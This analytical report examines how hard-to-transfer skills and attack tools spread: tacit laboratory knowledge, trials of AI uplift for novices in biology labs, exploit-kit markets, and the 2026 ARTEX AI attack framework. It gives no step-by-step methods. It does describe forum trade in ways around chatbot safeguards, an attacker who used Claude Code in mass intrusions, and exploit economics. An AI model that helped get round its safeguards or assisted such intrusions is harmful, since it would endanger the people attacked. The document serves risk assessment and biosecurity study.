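The classic evidence comes from *The TEA Set*, in which the sociologist Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could make the simpler version in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried.

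The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one. Four of the 12 knowledge transfers Collins mapped involved people moving for a long period. One visit was often not enough, and builders who went home and failed then visited or telephoned again.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives an example of what laser builders missed when they worked from a circuit diagram. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. The diagram shows that the two are connected but not how far apart they sit, so these builders put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Anyone who had seen a working laser had also seen the frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

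The teachers didn't always know what mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

But some of what the articles left out was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always shows that you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it. Some hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. The point about the wire can also be stated in one sentence, once somebody knows that it matters. Fuller articles might have helped, so the failure of written sources is weaker evidence for tacit skill than it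 first appears.

Teaching also takes time. The most advanced British laboratory became harder to approach as enquiries piled up. Someone can send a file to a thousand people in an afternoon, but a practitioner can teach only a few at once. In the simple contagion model, this limit keeps β, the rate at which each adopter converts others, low. Collins also reported in a later book, *Changing Order* (1985), that nobody succeeded when their only help came from a go-between who had not built the laser.

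### Many lessons from one teacher

Suppose that success depends on three details that no article mentions, and that each visit to a working laboratory has a 50% chance of revealing each of them. After v visits, the chance that a visitor has learned all three is

(1 − 0.5^v)³

The table compares this with a simple contagion that has the same chance of success on the first visit.

| Visits | Chance of knowing all three details | Chance if every visit succeeds independently |
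|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 42% | 23% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 82% | 41% |

The second visit adds more than the first because the visitor still remembers what they learned on the first. This doesn't meet Centola and Macy's definition of complex contagion, which requires different sources, because all four visits can be to the same laboratory. The figures would still look like complex contagion if plotted as an exposure curve. This kind of skill needs a lasting tie but not a wide bridge, so one patient teacher could bring it to a distant community.

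The example also suggests that AI might greatly shorten the time a newcomer needs with a teacher, though not eliminate it. If a model supplied two of the three details, the first visit would have a 50% chance of providing the third, and each later visit would add less than the one before, as in simple contagion.

### Skill that belongs to a team

Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* distinguishes personal tacit knowledge, which individuals build up through practice, from communal knowledge, which a team creates together and no single member fully has. Communal knowledge tends to disappear when the team splits up. If this is right, passing on communal knowledge may require several members of the team at once, which would make it one of the better candidates for higher-order contagion.

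Ouagrham-Gormley describes two biological weapons that a Soviet institute designed and sent to other sites for production. The sites received samples and extensive written protocols, but could not produce the weapons until the designers came to help. At a site in Kazakhstan, production took five years. A visiting team filled the gaps in knowledge, but the staff then needed three more years of testing to adapt the process to their plant and conditions. The resulting weapon differed from the original.

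These were large state programmes, and a small group might settle for much less. The years of adaptation also look more like new research than teaching, so more contact with the designers might not have shortened them much. Still, it wasn't enough for the sites to have nearly everything that can be shipped.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. In an article for The Independent, they recall that physicists on the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought its work would not be difficult enough. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie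 and Spinardi conclude that if people stopped designing these weapons, the skill could fade and the weapons would become partly "uninvented". A contagion model would represent this loss of skill as dropout.

An American experiment in the 1960s is a partial counterexample. According to Nautilus, the Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists because they lacked knowledge of nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design but did not build the weapon. This result is compatible with the history of Los Alamos if people can learn more from documents about designing a weapon than about building one.

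State hacking seems to need a similar mixture. In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Smeets argues that a military cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation together. Exploits and tools can leak or be sold, so they can spread much as model weights do. People and organisation are harder to copy. A state that steals a rival's tools may still lack staff who can choose a target, adapt the tools to it and keep the operation hidden.

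Contact can matter even when a technique needs little money or technology. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, found that suicide terrorism, one such technique, spread through direct links between armed groups. A group that adopts it has to change how it recruits and organises, which Horowitz argues is harder for older groups with settled habits. The study is better evidence that contact matters than of how much contact a group needs, because a link could mean one conversation or months of joint training.

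### The case that the barrier is overstated

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. In their view, people can put into words much of what makes technical work succeed, so a language model can supply it. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who successfully carried out complex chemical work. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate.

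The Norwegian case proves that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills, but one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed. The conversations with the models provide evidence about their advice, but nobody had to follow it in a laboratory. Ouagrham-Gormley responds to this kind of argument by saying that tips that can be written down are only one form of tacit knowledge. A novice also can't tell when the advice is wrong, and even correct instructions need adjusting to local equipment and materials.

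A more useful version of the objection divides tacit skill by how long it takes to learn. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, give these rough times for laboratory work:

| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
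| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

The times come from the experience of scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, not from a controlled comparison. If they are about right, a teacher makes the manual techniques quicker to learn but isn't essential. Jia and colleagues add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so basic skills aren't rare.

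The two sides mostly disagree about which of these skills an actor needs to cause serious harm. Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. Ouagrham-Gormley points out that producing a biological agent is only an early stage of making a weapon, and that each later stage needs different expertise. Both could be right about different kinds of attack.

### Novices at the bench

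Two trials have put novices in a real laboratory with and without AI, and a third tested them on computer-based biology.

| Trial | People | Models | Result with AI | Result with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 | ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 |
| Active Site laboratory trial | 153 | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 4 of 77 completed the core tasks | 5 of 76 |
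| Computer-based trial | 57 | Mostly the same generation | 4.16 times as accurate | Baseline |

In the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten laboratory employees with no bench experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure, five of them with AI. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur about 26% of the time, given four successes in total. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. The paper reports a total of three for the other group, but its counts of one success at each attempt add up to two. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

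An earlier version of the pilot used a model with vision and speech. Its instructions to volunteers often included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one.

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the much larger trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given goals and a list of materials, but no protocols or technical instruction. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 became available before the trial ended. The developers' safety classifiers were off.

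In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

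AI looked more helpful on other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

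The internet-only group's results are also relevant to the dispute about tacit skill. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells by sight. The researchers had expected this to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the group learned to do it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that videos can replace some of what a person would learn by watching a practitioner.

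Active Site blocked email and messaging in both groups of its trial, so the trial measured how far people get alone. Neither this trial nor the Los Alamos pilot included a group with a human teacher. Nobody seems to have measured how AI compares with the human contact it might replace.

Biologists and experienced forecasters had expected a larger effect, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit. They presumably think an outbreak depends on much besides laboratory skill.

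### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Novices' low success at the bench could mean that they lacked manual skill, or that the models gave them bad plans. To find out which, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. They looked at a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which a person can do entirely on a computer.

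Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had used a combination of materials that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which made a lack of manual skill appear to be the main reason so few succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and later used the wrong ones.

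This attributes a good part of the failure to the models rather than the novices. But 17 people with a workable plan still failed, and those who planned correctly may have been more able than the rest. If all 60 people who requested any materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as actually did. That is a rough upper estimate, so better advice alone would still have left most of the group of 77 unsuccessful.

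Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes the team found, and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect a larger benefit today, but a new trial would have to confirm it, because people who get correct advice at one step may just get stuck at the next.

### Planning and troubleshooting

Evidence that AI helps is much stronger for work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 10 people without a scientific background on written questions and 47 people with technical backgrounds on longer coding problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

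The models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, so people lost some of the benefit through how they asked or which answers they believed. Using a model well is also a skill that could spread between people like any other. But in the Active Site trial, participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so practice with a chatbot may not be enough.

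Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar advantage in planning. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute tested feasibility in a real laboratory. It also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This is consistent with the Active Site result, in which a few novices succeeded both with and without AI.

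Since these trials, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5. The newer evidence mostly concerns what models know. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 models tested beat experts on questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting with human pathogens, scoring between 48.3% and 61% against the experts' 31%. The report warns that the test does not measure success in a laboratory. The Active Site trial justifies this warning. One of its authors recalls for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions before novices used it in the laboratory.

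System cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model, contain some evidence about people with more training. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from earlier in 2026, reports that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning task with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. Reviewers judged none of the plans fully viable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring disciplines may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They could gain more in laboratory work than novices, because they already have some manual skill and can spot bad advice. However, there seems to be no published laboratory trial of such people.

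Developers have started to test models on work closer to the bench. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw results from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and failed runs. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but models still fall short on some of this work. Recognising common failures is in the middle of the range that Jia and colleagues describe, so progress here would remove months of learning. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test that goes further by asking the model to carry out a laboratory workflow itself, though only in simulation and with harmless organisms.

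Real laboratories can already do some of this. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in plain language into experiments and run the equipment. Its users need less practical skill, but people built the laboratory, prepared its reagents and dealt with some of its breakdowns. Its demonstrations did not involve living cells. Someone who lacks bench skill would instead need access to such a laboratory, which is much harder to copy than a file.

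### Learning without a teacher

AI may matter less as a perfect substitute for a teacher than as a way for some people to manage without one. Let s be the share of interested people who have a skill. It changes according to

ds/dt = (a + βs)(1 − s) − γs

Here *a* is the fraction of unskilled people who teach themselves each month, β is the rate at which skilled people teach others, and γ is the rate at which people lose the skill. This is the Bass model from the discussion of weights, with forgetting added.

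Suppose γ is 0.1 and β is 0.05, so that the average skilled person trains only half a successor before losing the skill. If nobody can learn alone, the skill dies out. If just 1% of unskilled people teach themselves each month, the share of people with the skill settles at about 15%. Without any teaching between people it would settle at 9%, so teaching adds about 6 percentage points. With teaching, doubling the self-taught rate to 2% raises the share to 24%.

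The Active Site trial suggests that *a* was above zero before AI, at least for people with a good laboratory and 156 hours to work in it. The pooled estimate of 1.42 is the best available guide to how much mid-2025 models increased it, and newer models have probably increased it further. The communal skill that Ouagrham-Gormley describes could behave quite differently. Participants in the laboratory trials worked alone, and a model that can guide one person through a procedure may be less able to replace a team whose members have learned to work together.

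## How exploit kits spread among attackers

Laboratory skill is hard to package, but criminals were packaging one kind of hacking skill long before modern AI. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and writing a reliable one takes expertise and time. An exploit kit is a set of exploits that developers sell or rent to others. Kits have existed since at least 2006 and are the best-documented case of packaged tools replacing skill.

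### What a buyer still needs

The classic exploit kits attacked people through their web browsers. A victim opened a web page that an attacker had prepared or broken into, and the page redirected the browser to a server running the kit. The kit picked an exploit that suited the victim's software, so the attacker didn't need to understand the flaw it used. If the exploit worked, the kit installed a program of the attacker's choice.

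In 2012, attackers could buy an exploit kit outright, rent a server with the kit already running, or pay a service for each computer it infected, according to *Manufacturing Compromise* by Grier, Ballard and colleagues.

| What an attack requires | Bought kit | Rented server | Pay-per-infection service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Included | Included, with updates | Included |
| Server and web addresses | Buyer's job | Included | Included |
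| Victims | Buyer's job | Buyer's job | Included |
| Malware to install | Buyer's job | Buyer's job | Buyer's job |
| A way to make money | Buyer's job | Buyer's job | Buyer's job |

The buyer of a kit needed visitors to infect, and Blackhole, the most popular kit, infected only about 9% to 14% of them. The buyer also had to make money from the infected computers, for example by stealing bank passwords or selling fake antivirus software. Other criminals sold much of what buyers needed to do both. One service paid website owners between $0.80 and $3 for every thousand visitors they sent. A newcomer could therefore buy what they lacked from several sellers without having to know them personally.

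Grier and colleagues studied how much criminals relied on kits by examining 77,000 malicious web addresses and over 10,000 different programs that such addresses tried to install. They ran the programs in an isolated network, sorted them by behaviour, and found at least 32 families of malware, including many of the most prominent at the time. Blackhole was behind 29% of the addresses. Kits of all kinds were behind about 47% of the sites that led victims to an attack. The true share may be higher, because most of the other sites linked straight to a malicious program and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved.

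These figures count web addresses, and a few attackers can run many of them. Blackhole installed the widest range of malware, which suggests it had many separate customers. But 92% of the sites leading to Incognito, the second most popular kit, installed the same password-stealing program, so Incognito may have had far fewer customers than its popularity implies.

### Copies and subscriptions

Early kits were sold like ordinary software. A licence for one called Phoenix cost $400 in 2009 and $2,200 by 2012, and the buyer could usually use it indefinitely. Blackhole's author also rented out a server for up to $500 a month and handled the updates and web addresses. This was valuable because the web addresses that hosted exploits disappeared after a median of 2.5 hours.

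A copied kit works without further contact with its author, but it becomes less effective over time. In *MalwareLab*, Allodi, Kotov and Massacci measured how quickly this happens. They collected 34 kits that had leaked from criminal markets, some of which had missing parts or would not run, and tested ten that worked. Their targets were simulated home computers running Windows, with randomly chosen browsers and plug-ins released between 2005 and 2013. They replaced the malware with a harmless program that reported each successful infection.

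As a group, the kits worked well against software from before about 2010 and much worse against newer versions. Eleonore infected roughly half of the computers with software from 2006 to 2008, but its infection rate fell quickly on newer software. Crimepack and Shaman's Dream still infected some computers with software from 2010 to 2012. Six of the ten kits performed identically to one another throughout, which suggests that their sellers had copied one another or that one author was selling the same product under several names.

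In an earlier attempt at the experiment, the team found that each exploit either always worked against a vulnerable computer or never did. Success therefore depended on the victim's software and hardly at all on the attacker's skill. Skill mattered more in getting a leaked kit to run, since even these researchers could not deploy all of theirs.

The difference between copies and subscriptions became important in October 2013, when Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, known as Paunch. Updates stopped, the existing exploits worked on fewer computers as people patched their software, and customers moved to rival kits. Suppose that patches remove 10% of a kit's remaining targets each month. An attacker with a working copy could still reach 28% of the original targets a year after the arrest, but one who had rented a server that was now offline could reach none.

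In the simple contagion model, the arrest raised the dropout rate for all of Blackhole's customers at once. But they still had their malware, their sources of victims and their ways of making money. Each lacked only one ingredient, an exploit kit, which one new supplier could provide. Grier and colleagues had warned the year before that if one kit disappeared, many others could take its place.

### Buying from a criminal market

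Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied this trade from inside a Russian market that sold kits including Blackhole. Getting in took about six months. After a prominent member was arrested in 2013, the administrators had started checking applicants' backgrounds and requiring proof that they controlled accounts on related hacking forums and had been active there. Allodi doesn't name the arrested member, but it may well have been Paunch.

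Admission therefore required a reputation in several places, which is the closest this evidence comes to complex contagion. Once admitted, a member needed only one seller. The market punished fraudulent sellers and offered escrow, in which a trusted third party holds the payment until the buyer has the product. These rules can replace several independent recommendations, so in a well-run market, a product that would otherwise spread by complex contagion may spread through single purchases.

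Allodi found 38 products on sale between 2010 and 2017, containing 89 exploits for 57 different flaws.

| Product | Number on sale | Average price | Average number of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits sold separately | 26 | $2,973 | 1.5 |
| Malware with exploits built in | 6 | $1,735 | 1.5 |
| Exploit kits, rented for a week to a month | 6 | $694 | 6.8 |

Renting a kit cost about $100 per exploit on average, compared with roughly $2,000 for an exploit sold separately, although renters had to pay again to keep using the kit. Kit rentals also became cheaper over the period. Some exploits appeared on their own before they appeared in kits, so unskilled buyers might eventually be able to use a flaw that only skilled buyers could use at first.

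Allodi then checked whether Symantec, a large antivirus company, had detected each exploit in mass attacks. It had detected 66 of the 78 that had been on the market for at least a year. Exploits in a product that cost twice as much had roughly half the odds of being detected, while those in a product whose advertisement drew twice as many replies had roughly double the odds. The link with replies could reflect reinforcement, if other members' comments reassured buyers, but a good product would attract both comments and users without it. Both estimates are rough because only 12 exploits in the sample went undetected.

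### Why attackers wait

Even with exploits on sale, mass attackers use few of the flaws available to them. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites studies that found attacks on only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws. The paper attributes this to the cost of preparing a new exploit, most of which an attacker pays upfront. Continuing to use an old exploit costs very little, so it makes sense to keep using it until it no longer earns enough.

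In their model, the number of computers an exploit can reach falls as people install patches:

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

Here N₀ is the number at the start and λ is the rate of patching. A simplified version of the attacker's decision shows where the delay comes from. Suppose a fresh exploit earns V over its lifetime and costs C to prepare. After t months, the old exploit can still earn Ve^(−λt), so replacing it with one that reaches every computer gains the attacker V(1 − e^(−λt)). This exceeds the cost only when

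t > −ln(1 − C/V) / λ

If V is $10,000 and λ is 0.1 per month, an attacker who must spend $5,000 on a new exploit should wait about seven months. At $8,000 the wait is 16 months, and at $1,000 it is one month. If the new exploit costs more than it could ever earn, the attacker never replaces the old one.

The full model makes three predictions about mass attackers:

- They exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, because a second exploit for the same version reaches hardly any new computers.
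- They mostly choose flaws that are easy to exploit reliably, because these cost less to prepare.
- They are slow to take up new flaws.

Allodi and colleagues tested the predictions on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, covering up to three years. They compared successive attacks on the same computers, using a dataset of about 2.3 million entries. The later attack usually targeted the same flaw as the earlier one. A different flaw became the more likely target only when the attacks were about 800 days apart, and at 1,000 days, about 20% of attacks still used the same exploit.

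The prediction of one flaw per version mostly held, although the results for server software were mixed. Internet Explorer seemed to be an exception only because of a single pair of flaws. The published attack code for one was almost a copy of the code for the other, so adding the second exploit would have taken almost no extra work.

The evidence supports the model's general picture better than its details. The statistical analysis explained only around a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge two other explanations for the slow turnover. Perhaps only a handful of people can write good exploits, although the number of competing sellers makes this less likely, or attackers may have trouble finding suppliers. The second possibility matters a great deal here, because contact between criminals would then limit the spread, whereas it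 plays no part in the work-averse model. Symantec's records can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because they don't identify who carried out the attacks.

Work aversion can also look like complex contagion. An attacker may ignore a new exploit for months because the old one is still profitable, but seem to be waiting for enough contacts to adopt it. And if a widely installed patch disables an exploit that many attackers share, they will all look for a replacement at about the same time. The sudden rise in adoption would resemble a cascade even if no attacker had influenced another.

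Before modern AI, the delay between the public disclosure of a flaw and the sale of an exploit for it was already shrinking by roughly 30% a year in the Russian market. AI could shorten it much further by making exploits cheaper to prepare. In the simplified calculation, reducing the cost from $5,000 to $1,000, which is roughly the cost of each Firefox exploit produced with GLM-5.3, cuts the delay from seven months to one. Real attackers would benefit that much only if the cheap exploits were reliable enough for mass use.

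### Coruna and DarkSword

Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told CyberScoop that iPhone exploits had largely been limited to states because they were among the most expensive to develop. Two recent kits have made them available to ordinary criminals.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 exploits for iPhone software released between 2019 and 2023. Google's researchers saw three different users in 2025. The first, in February, was a customer of a commercial surveillance company. In July, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, a suspected Russian espionage group was using the kit on Ukrainian websites. By December, a Chinese criminal group had put it on fake gambling and cryptocurrency sites. The espionage group had attacked only selected visitors from one region, while the criminals attacked vulnerable iPhones anywhere and tried to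 steal cryptocurrency.

Coruna may have started with a government contractor. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) recounts that two former employees of the American company L3Harris told TechCrunch its hacking division had developed at least part of the kit. How it then reached a Russian group and later a Chinese one is unknown. Google's researchers suspect a market in second-hand exploits, but they saw the kit only in use and did not see it change hands.

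The order of the sightings is also weak evidence about who supplied whom, because the dates show only when Google noticed each group. Each user could have passed the kit to the next, a single broker could have sold it to all three, or someone could have stolen it.

There is more evidence of how DarkSword, a kit for newer iPhones, spread. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that the first known user attacked people in Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Later that month, Google linked activity in Turkey to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, and in January 2026 it saw another of the company's customers using the kit in Malaysia. The Russian group that had used Coruna was using DarkSword in Ukraine by December 2025.

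The Russian group's copy did not work on iOS 18.7, but the copies Google had seen elsewhere in November did, so the group probably didn't get its copy from the other users' latest versions. A shared supplier selling different versions at different times would explain this, as would an earlier, unseen handover. The group also used both kits, which suggests a lasting relationship with a supplier, though it could have found them separately.

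In March 2026, someone published a version of DarkSword on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Android Authority's *A severe iPhone exploit is now public, and anyone can use it* (2026) reported the leak on 24 March and included warnings from security experts that the kit could be used without special knowledge of iPhones. Two days later, the security company Proofpoint saw a second Russian group sending emails that led to DarkSword. That group had not previously attacked Apple devices, according to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the group was using the same version as the first Russian group, and that nobody knew whether any of its attacks had succeeded.

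Antipov (2026) reports in *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* that seven or eight independent groups were using the leaked code by August. This rise partly reflects better detection, since investigators can search for code they already have. Even so, the code spread quickly for a kind of attack that until recently was limited to states.

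Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, tracked one of these new users, a group that buys online advertisements to lead iPhone owners to exploits from the Coruna and DarkSword families. The group didn't write the kits but supplies victims for them. Between May and November 2026, it used more than 480 web addresses and aimed advertisements at over 47 countries.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* that ordinary thieves now account for three quarters of iPhone spyware infections. Thieves infect as many phones as they can, while spies choose their targets, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of the attacking groups are thieves.

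By March 2026, Apple had fixed all the flaws that DarkSword uses. But a Ukrainian government report from September still listed the kit among the tools in use against Ukrainian targets (Antoniuk, 2026, *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*). Patches protect only the people who install them, and in December WhatsApp said it would require users with vulnerable iPhones to update (The Hacker News, 2026, *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS*).

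### Contagion or market

The leaked version of DarkSword comes closest to simple spread. One download supplied the exploits, and a group with no record of attacking iPhones was using them within days. But the new users could get the code from a public website, without contact with one another. The equation for open releases of model weights therefore fits better than person-to-person contagion. In that equation, a fixed fraction of interested people download a copy each month.

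The evidence for complex spread is much weaker. Vetted markets require an established reputation, and widely discussed products are used more, but nobody has recorded how many users or recommendations each buyer encountered before adopting a kit.

A market explains the rented kits better than contagion does. In a contagion, every adopter can become a source, but someone who rents a server has nothing to pass on. Sellers also have a reason to prevent copying, and some kits had licences tied to particular web addresses. The number of users then depends mainly on the price, the number of sellers and how much money an attack can make. A market also explains the aftermath of Paunch's arrest, which cut off a large share of the supply but left demand that rivals could meet.

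The way a kit spreads can change. DarkSword seems to have begun as an expensive product with a few customers, and the leak made it free to anyone. During 2025, Coruna could have spread through one broker who sold it to all three groups, or each group could have passed it to the next. Arresting the broker early enough would have kept it from the Chinese criminals in the first case, but in the second the Russian group could still have supplied them after the arrest.

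## How AI attack frameworks spread in 2026

An AI attack framework is software that directs AI agents through the stages of a network intrusion, using a model that the user connects separately. It does more than an exploit kit, which gets an attacker into a computer but leaves them to work out what to do there. In the autumn of 2026, thousands of installations of one such framework, ARTEX, appeared on the internet. A few months earlier, the largest study of how cybercriminals use AI had found almost nothing like it.

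### What criminals were doing before ARTEX

Hughes and colleagues first published that study in March 2026. They searched cybercrime forums for words connected with AI and kept 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. Two researchers read 3,203 of them, including 600 chosen at random and 2,603 that a language model picked because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. The random threads showed that AI-assisted coding was a fairly small topic, though someone who read only the model's selection would have thought it was common.

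Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two possible futures. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", a criminal can buy a whole gang's work in one package, and AI agents carry out most of it. In the milder one, "vibercrime", chatbots help people write code, but criminal businesses otherwise stay much the same. They also looked for narrower changes, such as skilled hackers working faster, agents taking over administration, more convincing fraud, and a trade in methods for bypassing models' safeguards.

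By the end of 2025, the evidence was closer to vibercrime, and there wasn't much of it. Forum members talked eagerly about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, but hardly anyone described using one successfully. One well-known product soon left the market, and people claiming to be its developers said it was just ChatGPT with its restrictions removed. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of AI discovering a new software flaw, and no market for agents that could run criminal servers or launch attacks. After 2024, forum members complained that ways around the safeguards of mainstream models were hard to find and usually stopped working within about a week.

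In a later sample, which runs to 10 July 2026, forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude in large numbers from January, mostly for ordinary programming. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it without expertise. Others announced that they had finished an AI-built project, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

Successful attackers have good reason not to describe their methods on forums that anyone can join, so those forums are a poor place to look for them. Hughes and colleagues reply that real gains would have produced a visible trade in guides and adapted tools, which they didn't find. But at least one attacker was well ahead of the forums. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a server that an attacker left open to the internet and investigators found by April. The attacker had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,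 and a second agent program to help run an operation that scanned millions of targets and made more than 900 break-ins. The attacker had adapted these general-purpose programs for the operation, and a ready-made framework saves others that work.

### Counting ARTEX consoles

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), though Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August. The developer said it was for authorised security testing. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and specialised AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out. (The FBI calls these "super intelligence" agents, by which it just means AI.)

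Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The FBI links it to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions, and to an attack on users of a cloud backup service that exposed more than 2,250 other customers' systems to intrusion. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. On 8 October, the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

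By then other people had copies. They published forks, which are copies that others can change and republish, and a commercial version also appeared. This is much like the trade in adapted tools that Hughes and colleagues had expected if AI became really useful to criminals, except that it grew up on a mainstream site for programmers. It also fits their view that the criminal underground rarely invents technology and mostly adapts what legitimate industry produces.

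Anyone who runs ARTEX must host its web console, and scanners can recognise consoles left open to the internet. According to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), researchers at the security company Intezer found 8,427 such consoles in scans from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after ARTEX was withdrawn. Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after 8 October.

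Other counts are lower. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) reports that the scanning company Censys saw 1,465 exposed hosts. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) covers 15 frameworks, including ARTEX.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Published 5 November | ARTEX hosts | 1,465 |
| FBI, citing researchers | Early November | ARTEX consoles | Over 1,600 |
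| Shadowserver Foundation | One day, 23 November | Consoles of 15 frameworks | About 4,200 |
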